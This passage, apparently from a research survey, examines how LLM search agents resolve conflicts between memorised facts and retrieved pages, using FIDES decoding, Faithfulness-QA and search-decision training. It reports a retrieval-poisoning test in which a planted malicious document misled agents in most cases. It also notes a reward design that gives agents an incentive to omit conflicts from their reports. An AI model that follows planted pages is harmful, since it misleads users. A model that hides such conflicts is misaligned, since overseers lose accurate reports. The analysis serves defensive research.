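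Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the data, so they report no measured gain. They also didn't check what any particular model has memorized. An item contains a knowledge conflict only if the model has memorized the original answer, so many items may be ordinary reading exercises for a small model.

Training only on altered passages could also teach a model to accept whatever it reads. The dataset keeps the original passages, so a developer could include both versions. Ju and colleagues also mention an earlier method, Knowledge-Aware Fine-Tuning, that combines altered passages with irrelevant ones. A model trained on this mixture should learn to ignore some passages in its context. But if the training answer always agrees with any relevant passage, the model still gets no practice in rejecting a false one.

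### Changing the answer as the model writes it

*FIDES*, by Yu and colleagues, leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it picks each word. The model calculates its scores for the next token twice, once with the document in its context and once without. FIDES then combines them:

final score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

Suppose the answer on the page is B, but the model learned A in training. With the page, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8, so the model would normally write A. Without the page, A scores 3.0 and B scores 0. If α is 0.8, the final score is 1.8 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 3.0 = 1.2 for A and 1.8 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 0 = 3.24 for B, so the model writes B.

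Some earlier methods used the same α for a whole response. FIDES sets α separately for each token, using three signals of conflict: how much the document changes the model's word probabilities, how much it changes the activations, and how much the model's prediction shifts between its middle and final layers. In one test, α averaged 0.84 for tokens in the answer and 0.25 for function words such as "the". This concentrates the correction on the words where the model's memory and the document are most likely to conflict.

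Yu and colleagues tested the method on passages whose answers they had changed, so their results directly measure overrides. Across three question sets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of answers that followed the altered passage rose by 14 to 28 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on PopQA, it rose from 78.1% to 92.5%. The method also reduced the effect of irrelevant documents. When the researchers added enough of them to make up half of the material, accuracy fell by 5.7 points with FIDES and 12.8 without it.

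This is strong evidence that a method can make answers follow a passage, but the tests used passages supplied by the researchers, not pages an agent found by searching. With an agent, deleting a page might not produce a true "without document" version, because the agent's reasoning and later queries may repeat information from the page. FIDES also roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the model's internal activations.

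### Training an agent to say when it will use memory

Lin and colleagues train an agent to decide explicitly whether it needs to search, rather than trying to stop it from using memory. In the first stage, they train the model to answer questions both with and without a search tool, and reward correct answers in either case. They then have it answer each training question several times from memory, and label the question as answerable without search if at least half the answers are correct. In the second stage, they reward the model for reasoning about its own knowledge and reaching the decision that matches the label.

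When a user asks a question, the model first makes this decision. Its software then gives it a new prompt telling it either to answer from memory or to search. The new prompt leaves out the earlier reasoning, so when the model reads the pages, it won't see any guess it wrote while deciding. This could be a useful side effect, because the two-turn PopQA experiment suggests that such a guess can make an override more likely, but Lin and colleagues didn't test for it.

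With Qwen2.5-3B, the new agent answered 36.0% of questions correctly, compared with 38.1% for a version of Search-R1 that nearly always searched. The researchers report cutting unnecessary searches by 34–38%. But the agent often overestimated its knowledge. When it chose not to search, it could answer correctly from memory only about 45% of the time, compared with 53% for an agent built on Llama-3.2-3B.

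A monitor can still tell from the log when the agent skipped the search and answered from memory. In 44% and 48% of a sample of runs, two judge models also found reasoning in which the agent assessed its own knowledge and reached a clear decision, compared with about 7% for Search-R1. But once the agent does search, neither the decision nor the log shows whether its answer depends on what it finds.

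Lin and colleagues also placed a malicious document at the top of the first set of search results. The document misled Search-R1 in 91.7% of cases and the new agent in 76.7%. The new agent was safer because it read the document less often, not because it was better at rejecting it. It searched in only 80% of cases, compared with 97% for Search-R1. If the attack could succeed only when the agent searched, it worked in about 96% of the cases in which the new agent searched and 95% of those in which Search-R1 did.

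None of these studies tested a search agent that has a firm but outdated memory and finds an accurate page contradicting it, which is the situation that matters most in the chief executive example. The best evidence that training can make an agent's answers depend more on what it retrieves comes from cases where the search results were irrelevant or missing. For text that contradicts a model's memory, the best evidence comes from tests that gave the model a single passage.

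### Should the page always win?

Complete success may not be the right goal for this training, because an agent would then change its answer whenever its evidence changed, even when someone had planted a false page.

Some researchers accept this because they want models to follow the context over their memory. Ju and colleagues define the faithful answer to an altered passage as the one in the passage, even though it is false. There are good reasons to want this behaviour. A company's current policy determines its refund rule, so a model that remembers an older policy should ignore its memory. If the policy contains an error, the company can correct the document and expect the answers to change, whereas it can't easily correct a model's weights. Users can also check an answer against a document, but they can't inspect a model's memory.

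People who object to training models to depend on retrieved evidence want them to use the more reliable source, whether that is the evidence or memory. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their training may penalise a correct answer because it contradicts a false document. Yu and colleagues warn that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong evidence. This can do severe damage when a model has no good memory to fall back on, as *DeepStress* found with obscure facts.

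Those who want models to follow the retrieved documents can reply that checking those documents is a job for the search tool or a separate filter. That reply is reasonable when a company controls its own document collection, but much less convincing on the open web, where anyone can publish a page and a filter will miss some of the false ones.

Neither source deserves to win every time, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that pages are right 95% of the time and memory is right 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same mistake. They then disagree on 14.5% of questions:

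- page right, memory wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%
- memory right, page wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%
- both wrong: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

When the page and the model's memory disagree, the page is right about 66% of the time (9.5/14.5) and memory about 31%. If memory is instead right 98% of the time overall, the page is right in only 28% of disagreements and memory in 71%. A page can therefore be very reliable overall and still be the worse choice when it contradicts an answer the model reliably recalls.

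A single rule therefore can't suit both the birthplace of a famous scientist and the name of a current chief executive. The birthplace will never change and probably appeared many times in the training data, but the chief executive may have changed last week, however often the old name appeared. To choose the more reliable source, an agent would need to consider how quickly the fact can change, how recent the page is, and whether other independent sources agree. None of the training rewards described above measures any of these.

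Models already assess documents to some extent, but often by how plausible a claim seems, which helps with absurd errors but does little about believable ones. It can also lead a model to reject accurate but surprising news, as Gemini 3 did when Andrej Karpathy showed it articles from 2025. Training a model to rely less on surprising pages could make that failure more common. Augenstein found that passages shifted models most on facts that never change, which suggests that models don't reliably take into account how stable a fact is.

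Lai and Huang's experiments partly support both sides. A warning about misleading passages helped greatly with questions about older events, but much less with questions about events after a model's training data ended. If a developer trains an agent to always prefer its memory or always prefer retrieved evidence, that preference will be wrong for one of these groups of questions.

### Disclosing the conflict instead of settling it

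The agent could also report both answers and explain why it chose one. It might write that the retrieved page names B, that it had learned A in training, and that it is giving B because the page is from this week. The user still gets the right name if the page is accurate, and the conflict between the answers gives them a reason to look further in case the page is a hoax.

Disclosing a conflict between memory and retrieved evidence avoids having to decide in advance which source to trust, but it still requires judgement. A program that updates a thousand company records needs one name for each record, and perhaps nobody will read the explanations. An agent that reported every small discrepancy would also train its users to ignore the warnings. Disclosure works best for conflicts important enough for someone to check, and the agent has to recognise which ones those are.

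Luo and colleagues found that current models don't do this reliably. Some remedies for unsupported claims could make the problem worse. Under the reward in MedAgent-R1, every claim in the evidence summary needs a retrieved passage that supports it. As the formula is written, a sentence such as "I learned a different figure in training" would fail this requirement, because no passage could support it. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to mention conflicting evidence, but the reward gives the agent an incentive to omit conflicts with its own memory.

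A developer could instead directly reward a model for disclosing that the answer it remembers differs from the one in the passage. Faithfulness-QA contains much of the data needed, since each item has the original passage, the altered passage and both answers. But the developer would first have to ask the model each question without a passage. If the model doesn't give the original answer, training it to write that it remembers that answer would teach it to make false reports about its memory.

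For questions the model can already answer from memory, the training set should include accurate passages, false passages, and updates that make its memory out of date. A model that saw only false passages could learn to object every time. The reward would need to check both that the model described the conflict correctly and that it chose the right source, because a model can flag a false claim and still adopt it. The developer would then need to test whether training had changed more than the wording by swapping the pages on new questions and checking whether both the answer and the explanation changed as they should.
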